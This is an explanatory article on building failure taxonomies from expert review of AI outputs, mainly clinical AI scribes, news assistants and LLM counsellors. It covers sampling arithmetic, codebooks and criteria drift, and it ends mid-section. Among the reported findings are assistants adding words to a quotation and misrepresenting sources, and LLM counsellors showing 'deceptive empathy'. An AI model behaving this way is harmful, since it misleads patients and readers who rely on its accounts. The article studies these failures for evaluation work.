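# Failure taxonomies built from expert review of deployed AI outputs

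## What a failure taxonomy is and how expert review produces one

A failure taxonomy is a set of defined categories for the ways a system goes wrong. Aviation, engineering and medicine have used such taxonomies for decades, and researchers now build them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One method is expert review, in which people qualified in the relevant field read the system's output, write down what is wrong with it, and sort their objections into categories.

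Most of this work comes from medicine, and much of it concerns AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to correct and sign. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cites a directory that listed more than 88 scribe products in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier.

### One error, described three ways

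In an invented example, a woman sees her GP about a cough. While the doctor is getting out the stethoscope, she mentions that penicillin gave her a bad rash as a child. The doctor finds nothing alarming and advises rest. The scribe drafts a note: cough for six days, no fever, chest clear, rest and fluids, return if worse. Every statement in the note is true, but the penicillin reaction is missing.

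The failure mode is the observable way the output is wrong, which here is the omission of an allergy. Anyone with the note and a transcript can confirm it.

The failure reason is the proposed underlying cause of the error. Here, the microphone may have missed the remark, the model may have treated a childhood rash as irrelevant to a cough, or the note template may have had no field for allergies. All three would produce the same note, so a reviewer who names a reason is making an inference, and the note and transcript are often not enough to show whether it is right.

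Harm is what happens to the patient, and the same dropped allergy can lead to different outcomes. If the GP notices the omission and types the allergy back in, nothing happens. If the GP signs the note and a colleague prescribes amoxicillin (a penicillin) two months later, the outcome could be anything from no reaction to a fatal one. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, a study of emergency care for children before they reach hospital, has terms for these outcomes: a near miss never reaches the patient, a no-harm incident reaches the patient without hurting them, and a harmful incident hurts them.

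Patient-safety researchers separated these three things before AI scribes existed. The coding scheme in *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, a study of incident reports about injectable medicines, has separate codes for what happened, why the reporter thought it happened, and the outcome. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, distinguish failure reasons from failure modes for an AI system.

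Expert reviewers should rate harm separately from failure mode because neither the number of errors nor their typical severity is enough to show how much danger each failure mode poses. Draper and colleagues gave eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes, and four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, but only 5.3% of omissions scored 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations. Omissions still accounted for 60% of the serious errors because there were so many of them.

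Categories also need definitions, which reviewers keep in a codebook, the written rules for classifying failures. Draper and colleagues define an omission as a clinical detail from the consultation that the summary lacks. A hallucination, which other studies call a fabrication, is information with no basis in the audio, such as "no chest pain" when nobody had discussed chest pain. A factual inaccuracy contradicts the audio, such as by recording one week of symptoms when the patient had described a year. Small changes in wording can move an error between categories. If the scribe in the invented case had written "no known allergies", the error would have been a factual inaccuracy, though the danger to the patient would be much the same.

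### What a benchmark score summarises

Benchmarks are a more familiar way to judge language models than expert review. A question-answering (QA) benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. The best-known medical example, MedQA, draws on the United States medical licensing examination. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models on its 1,273 test questions. The best model scored 94.7%, compared with the 60% a human candidate needs to pass.

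Such a score shows only whether the model picked the right option. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model can do this by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training data. When they removed the options, mean accuracy across the models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Even a perfect score would not reveal the scribe's error, because the test doesn't involve writing a note.

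A rubric benchmark comes closer to real work. The model writes an open-ended answer, and a grader, usually another language model, marks it against criteria that someone wrote in advance. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, describe rubrics as the leading approach to assessing language models in medicine, where the earliest tests had relied on multiple choice. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, most of them affiliated with companies, including the maker of the scribe they tested, give the usual arithmetic. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w* for its clinical importance, the grader awards a satisfaction score *s* between 0 and 1, and the note's score is

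$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the rubric for the cough consultation gives weight 5 to the examination and plan, 3 to the history of the cough, and 2 to overall completeness. The draft that omitted the allergy earns full marks on the first two and, say, half marks for completeness, so it scores 100 × (5 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 90. A draft that omitted how long the patient had been off work could also score 90. The score summarises how far a note met the criteria but doesn't show what was missing.

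A criterion specifically about the penicillin reaction would fix this, but someone has to think to include it. When Farrow and colleagues planted clinical errors in otherwise unchanged answers, rubric scores often did not change, particularly for errors that the rubric's writers could not have foreseen. A score of 90 may still help a company choose between two versions of its product, but it is not much use to a GP deciding which part of the draft to reread before signing. A failure taxonomy can help with that kind of question.

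### The steps of the method, and where they come from

Put together from the studies that use it, the method has seven steps:

1. Choose the outputs to review, at random or by a rule that favours difficult cases.
2. Collect objections. Experts compare each output with its source (a recording, a transcript, a patient's record) and write down what is wrong.
3. Form categories by grouping objections that describe the same kind of error, and define each one in a codebook.
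4. Grade the harm each failure caused or could cause.
5. Check agreement by having reviewers judge the same items independently and counting how often they match, usually with a correction for chance.
6. Compare the categories with other sources, such as incident reports or observation of people at work.
7. Build checks, often with a language model as the judge, that look for the same failures in new outputs.

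Studies often stop partway through these steps or borrow one from elsewhere. The order still matters because a gap in one step carries into the later ones. For example, if no output chosen in step 1 involves a patient with an allergy, the taxonomy will have no category for omitted allergies, and nobody will build a check for them.

Software teams use a shorter version called error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, tell them to gather representative traces (records of users' interactions with a model), write open-ended notes on what went wrong, and then group the notes into a taxonomy. They call the note-taking "open coding" and the grouping "axial coding", terms from qualitative research, where social scientists use the same procedure to find themes in interview transcripts. They also recommend giving the job to one trusted person,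 a "benevolent dictator", where possible. This is quick, keeps the categories coherent, and removes the need for step 5, because there are no disagreements between reviewers.

Accident classification is an older source. For Air Materiel Command's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones collected 270 accounts of errors that pilots had made in reading aircraft instruments. They used recorded interviews and written reports, and asked each pilot to describe an error in detail. They wanted to improve instruments and reduce accidents. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the same taxonomy to errors made with cars and computers. The categories for mistakes in handling controls carried over fairly well, but the categories for misreading instruments did not carry over as well. This is a reason for caution about applying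 a taxonomy built on scribe notes to, say, legal drafting.

The method borrows from medical record review, in which clinicians search ordinary records for harm that nobody reported. In a trigger-tool review, for instance, they use a list of clues that a record needs closer reading.

### Four situations that pass for deployment

Strictly, a deployed output is one that an AI system produced in live use. Such outputs are hard to obtain because they contain patients' confidential information and belong to hospitals and vendors. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 11% involved real clinical integration, 22% simulated a workflow, and 67% used only benchmarks or retrospective data. Some studies therefore have "deployed" or "real-world" in their titles even though they had no access to live outputs, so it helps to check which of four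 situations a study is in.

The first is live use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, sent in about notes from real appointments. Comments like these can show that a kind of failure occurs in practice, but not how often, because a busy doctor may correct an error without reporting it. Not every complaint is a failure, either. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that the team behind a scribe called Hyperscribe investigated users' comments and attributed some to mistaken expectations. For example, a clinician expected a field to fill in automatically when it needed a manual trigger. The distinction seems fair, though the project's own team drew it.

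In the second situation, researchers run a model over real records after the fact. Normand and colleagues did this with a medication-review system and the records of 277 NHS patients. The histories are as complex as those seen in practice, but nobody treated a patient based on the output, so any grade of harm is a prediction.

The third situation is a commercial product run on recorded consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes, allowing a direct comparison that is almost never possible in live use. Although the products were deployed, these outputs did not come from live use. The consultations came from existing research collections or the researchers' own scripts, and the scribes had no patient record to draw on.

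The fourth is simulation, where researchers stage the consultation themselves. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), a physician edited transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read the scripts aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The residents then searched the 44 draft notes for errors, and two reviewers sorted each error into one of four types: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. There were 127 errors across 31 of the notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, while irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% and 25%.

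A simulation can establish with some confidence that a note omits something, because the script fixes what both parties said. It can also expose errors that no user would report. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, simulated encounters contained 20 known mistakes by an interpreter, and the two scribes tested carried 11 and 12 of them into the notes. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language would have had no reason to object to any of them. However, a simulation does not cover the range of ordinary clinics. Biro and colleagues acknowledge that real patients and clinicians vary more in language, tone and volume than people reading from a script, and that 11 cases in a controlled setting do not represent clinical work.

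The last two situations are similar, since the simulated studies also tested products on sale. They differ in whether the researchers staged the conversation for the test or used an existing recording, and *One note in three* includes both kinds.

### Taxonomies composed without reviewing outputs

Many published failure taxonomies involve no expert review. For example, *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes of applications built on language models, in three groups. Reasoning failures include hallucination and self-contradiction. Input and context failures include ambiguous prompts and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. System and operational failures include calls to software tools that do not exist and accuracy lost to cost-cutting.

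The paper describes no sample of outputs and no reviewers. Its fifteen entries rest on citations, and nine of them cite the same study by Cemri and colleagues on why groups of cooperating AI agents fail. The abstract names version drift (a change in behaviour after a model update) as one of the fifteen, but it is missing from the list. A team that had sorted actual outputs would probably have noticed the omission, because each category would have had examples and a count.

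The list also mixes failure modes, such as hallucination, which a reader can see in an output, with reasons for failure, such as cost-cutting and ambiguous prompts. An invented drug dose that appeared after a company switched to a cheaper model would belong under two headings, so two people counting failures with this list could get different totals from the same outputs. The dropped allergy doesn't fit well under any heading. The closest is loss of context, which covers earlier text that no longer fits in the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once), but that is an unlikely explanation for an error in notes from a short visit about a cough. Omission, the most common error in both of the simulated scribe studies, has no entry of its own. Vinay was writing about software systems in general, so the missing entry is less a mistake than a sign of how poorly a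 general list can fit a particular job.

Engineers can list failures in advance because they have a parts list. In failure mode and effects analysis, which dates from the late 1950s, they go through a system part by part and record how each could fail and what would follow. A clinical note has no equivalent list, and people who guess at its failures tend to guess the ones they have already heard of. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls writing a rubric before looking at any data a common mistake, and advises against asking a language model to invent the taxonomy.

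Farrow and colleagues' list of thirteen types of medical error is an intermediate case. They took the types from published studies, some of which had reviewed real outputs, and then revised them with a panel of clinicians. They wanted a varied set of errors to plant in test answers and did not claim that the set was exhaustive. A composed list is adequate for that purpose. It can also include dangers that a sample of ordinary outputs would almost never contain, such as prompt injection, which a reviewer could fail to find in thousands of routine consultation notes.

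## How outputs are chosen and experts' objections collected

The sample limits which failures a taxonomy can include, so a team has to decide how many outputs to read and how to pick them.

### How many outputs to read

Suppose a failure appears in a proportion *p* of outputs, and a team picks *n* outputs at random. The chance that one output is free of the failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are free of it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the team needs that figure to be 5% or less:

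$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 5% of outputs, a team needs to read 59 outputs. It needs to read 299 for a failure that occurs in 1% of outputs, and 2,995 for one that occurs in 0.1%. If a team reads 299 of an AI scribe's notes and finds no invented drug doses, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the scribe's notes contain one, but it can't conclude that the scribe never invents doses.

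In practice a team needs more outputs than this, because one example is rarely enough to define a category and reviewers miss things. If a failure occurs in 1% of outputs, the team would have to read about 630 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least three times. If reviewers catch only half the cases, they would have to read 598 to have a 95% chance of catching even one.

The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent, which they often aren't. The 44 draft notes in Biro and colleagues' simulation came from only 11 scripts. Suppose 5% of consultations include a remark of the kind that scribes tend to drop. Then 44 separate consultations would have a 90% chance of including at least one such remark, but 11 would have only a 43% chance, however many scribes listened to them.

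### Ways of picking them

In a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the failure rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in use, but reviewers spend most of their time on routine cases. For a stratified sample, the team divides the outputs into groups, such as specialties or languages, and then picks at random within each group, so that small groups are sure to appear. For a risk-enriched sample, the team takes more from groups where it expects failures to be common or dangerous, such as consultations about children's doses. A complaint-triggered sample consists of outputs that a user objected to.

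Enriched samples give a misleading overall failure rate unless the team corrects for the way it chose them. Imagine a clinic with 10,000 notes, of which 4% come from high-risk consultations. Half of the high-risk notes contain a failure, compared with 10% of the rest. Reviewers read 100 notes from each group and find 50 failures in one and 10 in the other. That is 60 failures in 200 notes, or 30%, but the true rate is much lower:

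$$0.04 \times 0.50 + 0.96 \times 0.10 = 0.116$$

To recover the true rate of 11.6%, the team weights each reviewed note by the number of notes it represents. Reviewers read 100 of the 400 high-risk notes, so each represents 4. Each ordinary note they read represents 96. The 60 failures therefore represent 50 × 4 + 10 × 96 = 1,160 of the clinic's 10,000 notes.

The correction removes the bias, but the estimate now depends almost entirely on the 100 ordinary notes. Its margin of error is about ±5.7 percentage points, compared with ±4.4 for a random sample of 200. However, the random sample would contain only about eight high-risk notes, four of them with failures, which are very few to build categories from. It is usually better to use an enriched sample to build a taxonomy and a random sample to estimate how often the scribe fails.

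Enrichment also depends on someone guessing correctly where the risk lies, so it shares part of the problem with lists written without looking at outputs. It is sensible to reserve some of the reading time for randomly chosen notes.

Complaint counts cannot be corrected in a similar way, because nobody knows how likely each failure was to provoke a complaint. If doctors report one in 20 wrong drug names but only one in 200 missing symptoms, equal numbers of complaints about the two would mean that missing symptoms were ten times as common.

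### What 467 comments can show

Dai and colleagues studied a complaint-triggered sample of feedback from live use at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Doctors in outpatient clinics could opt in to an AI scribe made by Abridge and type a comment about any note inside the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used it in 50,123 appointments. They left 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred appointments. Only 55 physicians left comments, and one of them wrote 151.

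The researchers grouped the comments with software that represents the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers and puts similar comments together. Some of the groups from the first pass had nothing to do with safety. One consisted of 22 comments from users pleased that the scribe had got the "s" in "restless legs syndrome" right. Another 148 comments did not fit any group, although they clearly included safety problems. The researchers then removed 77 irrelevant comments and ran the software again on the remaining 390, which produced eight clusters:

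| Cluster | Comments | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 (18.5%) | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses or plans |
| Sleep medicine | 67 (17.2%) | Missing symptoms of sleep disorders, missing phone number for the sleep centre |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 (15.6%) | Poor wording, misspelled names |
| Records of discussions | 59 (15.1%) | Missing discussion of surgery, diagnoses or examination findings |
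| Misattribution | 37 (9.5%) | Statements credited to the wrong person, confusion about who was present |
| Formatting | 34 (8.7%) | Disorganised notes, material in the wrong section |
| Assessment and plan | 32 (8.2%) | Missing or disorganised information |
| History, assessment and plan | 28 (7.2%) | Missing diagnoses and medication history, issues that nobody had discussed |

The percentages are shares of comments, so they don't mean that 18.5% of notes had a medication error. The clusters are also only a rough draft of a taxonomy. Misattribution is a failure mode, but "assessment and plan" is a section of the note and sleep medicine is a specialty, so a missing sleep diagnosis could reasonably fit several rows.

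The sleep cluster shows how much one person can affect a sample like this. Dai and colleagues attribute it to a single sleep specialist who left many comments. They conclude that the problems occurred, but not that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine.

They also tried to limit the influence of frequent commenters by keeping no more than ten comments from each physician, which affected five people. A sleep cluster of 13 comments appeared anyway. The selection rule may partly explain this, because the researchers kept the ten comments closest in meaning to each of the five physicians' averages, and a specialist's most typical comments tend to be about the specialty. But at least two physicians must have contributed to the cluster, since no one had more than ten comments. A random sample of notes from sleep clinics and other clinics would settle the question better.

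### Why silence is not evidence of safety

Physicians left no comment on the other 49,656 appointments, but the notes from those appointments may still contain errors. Physicians correct some errors without reporting them, and they may miss others or decide they aren't worth mentioning.

Very different error rates could produce the same number of comments. The hospital would have received about 500 comments if 2% of the UCSF notes contained an error and doctors reported half of them, or if 20% contained an error and doctors reported one in 20. Hospital incident-reporting systems have the same problem with under-reporting.

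*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford tool that lets clinicians ask a language model questions about a patient's record. Only about 5% of users gave feedback on its answers, and two-thirds of that feedback was positive. The team also sampled 10% of conversations from the tool's first three months of general use, regardless of user feedback, and used an automated method to compare the 719 summaries in the sample with the patients' records. On average, each summary contained 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

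The ratings and the error counts measure different things, since a summary with one wrong date can still deserve a thumbs up. An automated checker also makes mistakes. But many of these errors would be hard for a user to spot. In the pilot, they mostly involved the order of events, numerical values such as lab results, who had performed an action, and the overall plan of care. A clinician who asks for a summary to avoid reading a long record is unlikely to notice that two events are in the wrong order.

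### Getting experts to say what is wrong

The most thorough way to collect objections is to mark each issue against the source. The reviewer first reads the transcript or listens to the recording. They then go through the output one statement at a time, highlight anything wrong, and note the passage in the source that shows it. Finally, they go back through the source to look for anything missing from the output. This step is easy to skip, but reviewers who skip it will undercount omissions, because an omission leaves nothing in the output to highlight.

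Marking gives each objection a location and evidence that someone else can check. But it is slow, and the reviewer knows only what the source contains. A transcript in which the patient says "it hurts here" doesn't show where she was pointing. An outside reviewer may also object to gaps that the treating doctor would consider harmless, and seeing the AI's draft first can influence anyone's judgement.

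Comments at the point of care come from someone who was just at the appointment and knows what the patient meant and what the note is for. But busy people write very little. The UCSF comments included fragments such as "two things:" and "could not use", which don't help classify a failure. Comments also tend to reflect whatever annoys the user, so a missing phone number may get more attention than a missing symptom.

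Surveys are better at capturing impressions that build up over many appointments. Dai and colleagues also analysed 428 free-text survey responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used scribes from companies other than Abridge. Two members of the team coded each response independently and settled disagreements with a third. Some physicians complained of incorrect immunisation records, weak clinical reasoning and the burden of editing, none of which had formed a cluster in the app's comments. Others reported benefits, such as fewer of the typing mistakes doctors make when taking notes while listening. Survey complaints usually aren't attached to a particular note, so nobody can check whether the scribe was wrong, or whether ten physicians were describing ten errors or the same one.

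Users' edits can provide evidence from people who never comment. The team compares the draft with the version the clinician signed and lists every change. If the GP in the penicillin example types the allergy back in, the comparison shows the omission even though the GP reported nothing. It doesn't show why the clinician made a change. The GP might add an examination finding that nobody said aloud, or reword an accurate sentence as a matter of taste, so someone has to separate corrections from preferences. Errors the clinician overlooked don't appear in the edits, and these are the errors most likely to reach a patient.

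In a think-aloud review, the expert describes their thoughts while reading, and a researcher records them. This picks up doubts that a reviewer might not write down. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, used the technique with nine people who work with language models professionally. They heard participants grade outputs with an uncertain "I guess" or "sure", where a spreadsheet would have recorded only a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each session took between 45 and 75 minutes, so the method is impractical for reviewing hundreds of notes. Talking may also make people read more carefully than they would at work.

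Other techniques start from an event the expert remembers. The American psychologist John Flanagan set out the critical incident technique in 1954, drawing on wartime research with aircrew. The interviewer asks people with first-hand knowledge to describe specific occasions when something went notably well or badly, including what led up to the event, what each person did, and what resulted. The researcher then sorts the incidents into categories. Fitts and Jones's interviews with pilots used the same approach. With AI scribes, an interviewer might ask a GP about the last time a draft note nearly caused a problem. This can reveal the consequences of failures, including rare and serious ones that would probably not appear in a random sample of 300 notes. It misses small, routine errors because people forget them. Knowing how an incident ended can also change how someone remembers it.

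The critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying fire commanders, examines a single incident in much more depth. The expert first tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then builds a timeline with the expert and identifies each judgement they made. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, expected to happen, and considered doing instead. The last questions are hypothetical, such as what a less experienced person might have done.

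Suppose a GP caught a wrong dose in a draft note. Marking the note would show that the dose was wrong. A critical decision interview might show that the GP caught it because it was a normal adult dose and the patient was four years old. A designer could turn that clue into an automatic check. However, the interview is long, covers only one event, and doesn't show how common such events are. The method also depends on somebody having discovered the error.

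### Criteria drift

With any of these techniques, reviewers may change their minds about what counts as wrong during the review. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They observed it in people using EvalGen, their tool for helping users write automatic checks on a language model's output. Participants had to assess how well a model picked out the names of things, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Most began by asking the tool to suggest criteria, but two graded some outputs first.

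Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw an unexpected kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those that were mostly proper nouns. One of them twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. Another participant could not decide whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet had used a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

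The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found it useful, and one discovered rules that weren't in the instructions to the model. Participants still kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier grades.

Adding a criterion is usually an improvement, because the reviewer has learned about a failure they had not thought of. Relaxing a criterion to fit what the model usually produces is more worrying. A doctor who reads fifty notes that all leave out how long the symptoms lasted may stop marking the omission, even though it still matters just as much.

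Drift also distorts counts. Suppose 10 of 100 notes, spread evenly through the pile, omit an allergy, and a reviewer only starts marking the omission at note 61. The reviewer will count about four. If the first 60 notes came from one product and the last 40 from another, the second product will look worse even though both made the error equally often. Shuffling the notes beforehand makes the comparison fair, and rereading the early notes with the final criteria corrects the count.

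A study of nine people doing a short, artificial task is not much evidence of how far clinicians' criteria would drift. Doctors share professional standards for what belongs in a note, so their criteria should be steadier than those of someone judging hashtags for the first time. But they review for weeks instead of an hour, which leaves more time for drift. The basic observation is easy to believe, and it supports Husain's advice to look at the data before writing a rubric, though not independently, since Husain and Shankar have written guidance on error analysis together.

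### Journalists reviewing AI answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) applied expert review to journalism. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not pick them for difficulty. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their content removed the blocks for the test. The researchers staged the exchanges, but the assistants were products in public use.

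A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had produced them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a slant that the source lacks) and context. For each, the options were no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". For accuracy, "significant" meant that the error could materially mislead a reader. The journalists also described the significant issues in their own words.

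They found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of responses, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

The 45% figure has the same problem as the equal samples in the clinic example. The study included about 675 responses from each assistant, but the public doesn't use the four equally. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. If 80% of people's news questions went to ChatGPT and the rest were divided evenly among the others, users would encounter significant issues in about 38% of responses. The 80% is invented, but it shows how much the 45% figure depends on giving Gemini a quarter of the weight.

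The choice of questions also affects the results. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Because there were only 30 questions, replacing a few could noticeably change the overall result. The organisers acknowledge that they had to choose the questions well in advance, which left fewer fast-moving stories, a type assistants are known to struggle with.

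Some objections depended on knowledge that an outsider would probably lack. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a Radio France segment as evidence. The Radio France reviewer knew the segment was satire. The reviewer also noticed that the link led to a video from a British newspaper, and that Gemini had added words to a quotation.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since the same report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between products but could not remove a general suspicion of all of them. Project teams rechecked the evidence for every issue that a journalist had marked as significant. This would have removed some false alarms, but would not have caught serious errors that a journalist had missed or rated as minor.

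The EBU and the BBC then turned the journalists' findings into a taxonomy of 38 failure modes in seven groups, which they published as the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Fourteen of the 38 concern sourcing. The others include specific errors such as getting the order of events wrong, as when Copilot wrote in June 2025 that two stranded astronauts were expected back in February 2025. As an example of faulty logic, the toolkit gives an answer in which Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Musk's alleged salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

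The toolkit also lists sensitivity to the wording of a question, which a reviewer can't see in a single answer. Someone has to ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers, so the choice of outputs affects which failures reviewers can see.

The results apply to the assistants as they were in mid-2025. In an earlier round, published in February 2025, the BBC's reviewers had found significant issues in 51% of responses, and the comparable figure in the new study was 37%. By October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Advanced Television's news report *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the 45% figure.

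### Counsellors reviewing AI therapy sessions

Reviewers have to judge a counsellor's reply against professional standards because there is no source to check it against, as there is with a news answer (the article) or a clinical note (the recording). Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this over 18 months at Brown University for *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, mostly by listening to practitioners talk.

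The researchers followed seven peer counsellors from an online support service, all trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured form of talking therapy. The counsellors wrote prompts instructing various language models to act as CBT counsellors, then tested them by playing the client in 110 sessions. They met weekly to discuss the models' behaviour, and the researchers observed 60 of these discussions without advising on the prompts.

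Three licensed psychologists who had not worked on the prompts then independently reviewed 27 simulated sessions. To create these, the researchers took published transcripts of sessions between clients and human counsellors and had a model write the counsellor's replies. Each psychologist also gave a half-hour interview.

From this material, the researchers drew up a codebook of 41 codes, which they reduced to 15 risks under five themes: lack of contextual understanding, poor therapeutic collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and lack of safety and crisis management. One researcher then went back over every comment with the revised codebook, a sensible guard against criteria drift.

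Long-term discussion works well for finding failures that develop over a whole session. One of the 15 risks is rigid adherence to a method. In several sessions, the model kept labelling quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT term for seeing things in extremes. A reviewer who read only one of those replies might have found it reasonable. The counsellors also experienced the replies as clients, so they could object to feeling dismissed as well as to a wrong technique.

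The design can't show how often these failures happen. The researchers analysed what the counsellors said in their meetings, not the 110 sessions themselves, so a failure that nobody mentioned could have entered the framework only from another source. Group discussion may help people remember problems, but it can also lead them to see the same ones. The counsellors were trying to make the prompts work, and their sessions may not resemble those of someone in distress who turns to an ordinary chatbot. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3 and are now well out of date.

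The simulated sessions are also limited because the client's lines came from a conversation with a human counsellor and could not change in response to what the model wrote. The psychologists could judge that a reply was dismissive, for example, but could not see whether a client would have argued, withdrawn or ended the session.

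## How comments become categories and grades of harm

A review produces many objections, each in the reviewer's own words. The team then codes these into categories that someone else could apply to new outputs.

### From objections to a codebook

The coder first decides what to count. The unit can be a sentence, a paragraph, a whole note or a patient, and the choice changes the totals. If a scribe invents a dose of ibuprofen and writes it under both "medications" and "plan", that is two failures when the coder counts sentences and one when the coder counts notes with an invented dose. The unit also determines the denominator of the failure rate, so calculating the share of sentences that were wrong requires the total number of sentences.

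Next, the coder gives each objection a short label that stays close to the reviewer's words. Five objections to a GP's draft notes might be labelled "penicillin rash missing", "mother's breast cancer missing", "says no allergies but patient reported a rash", "left knee should be right knee" and "plan too wordy". An objection that contains two complaints gets two labels. Explanations such as "model ignored small talk" are best left out at this stage because they are guesses, and a guess is hard to remove once it has become a category name.

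The coder then groups the labels, and there is usually more than one way to do it. Grouping the five labels by failure mode gives two omissions, two contradictions of the source and one complaint about style. Grouping them by subject puts the two allergy labels together, although one describes missing information and the other a false statement. A team that wants to know whether its scribe leaves too much out would prefer to group by failure mode, while one planning an automatic check on allergies would prefer to group by subject.

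Each group needs a definition, with rules for what belongs in it. An entry in a scribe codebook might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Name | Omitted allergy |
| Definition | Someone mentions an allergy or drug reaction during the consultation, and the note does not record it |
| Include | Reactions that the patient plays down, such as a childhood rash |
| Exclude | Notes stating that the patient has no allergies (code as a contradiction); allergies recorded in the wrong section (code as misplaced text) |
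| Example | Patient says penicillin "gave me a bad rash"; the note does not mention penicillin |

The rules for inclusion and exclusion matter more than the definition, because coders seldom disagree about clear cases.

After defining the categories, the coder recodes every objection from the first one on, since the early labels were written before the rules. Any objection that still doesn't fit goes into a residual class, usually called "other". A large residual class suggests that the codebook lacks a category. Without a residual class, coders tend to push awkward cases into the nearest category, which gradually becomes harder to define.

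### Categories fixed in advance

Many teams give reviewers a ready-made list of error categories instead of letting them write their own labels. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, has the treating physician sort errors into seven categories, including factual errors, omissions, hallucinations, linguistic issues and contradictions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a live pilot in which physicians checked an AI scribe's notes for four types of error: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias.

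A fixed list is quick to use and makes it easy to compare products or months, but it works less well on failures its writers did not expect. One cluster of comments from San Francisco concerned statements credited to the wrong person. A physician in the pilot who saw such an error would have had to choose among four types that don't describe it.

Fixed categories can also overlap. Under the discharge protocol, an incorrect therapy is a factual error and a therapy that nobody discussed is a hallucination. If the document names the wrong drug, a physician could defend either label, and could also mark an omission because the right drug is missing.

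Categories drawn from the data fit it better than a published list does, but they take longer to make and are harder to compare with other teams' categories. Most teams start from a published list and change it when the outputs don't fit.

### The NHS medication-review study

Normand and colleagues developed their categories from the failures they saw and published enough detail for readers to check many of their decisions. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that OpenAI released in August 2025. They had the model read a patient's GP record, report any medication problem that needed action, and propose what to do about it.

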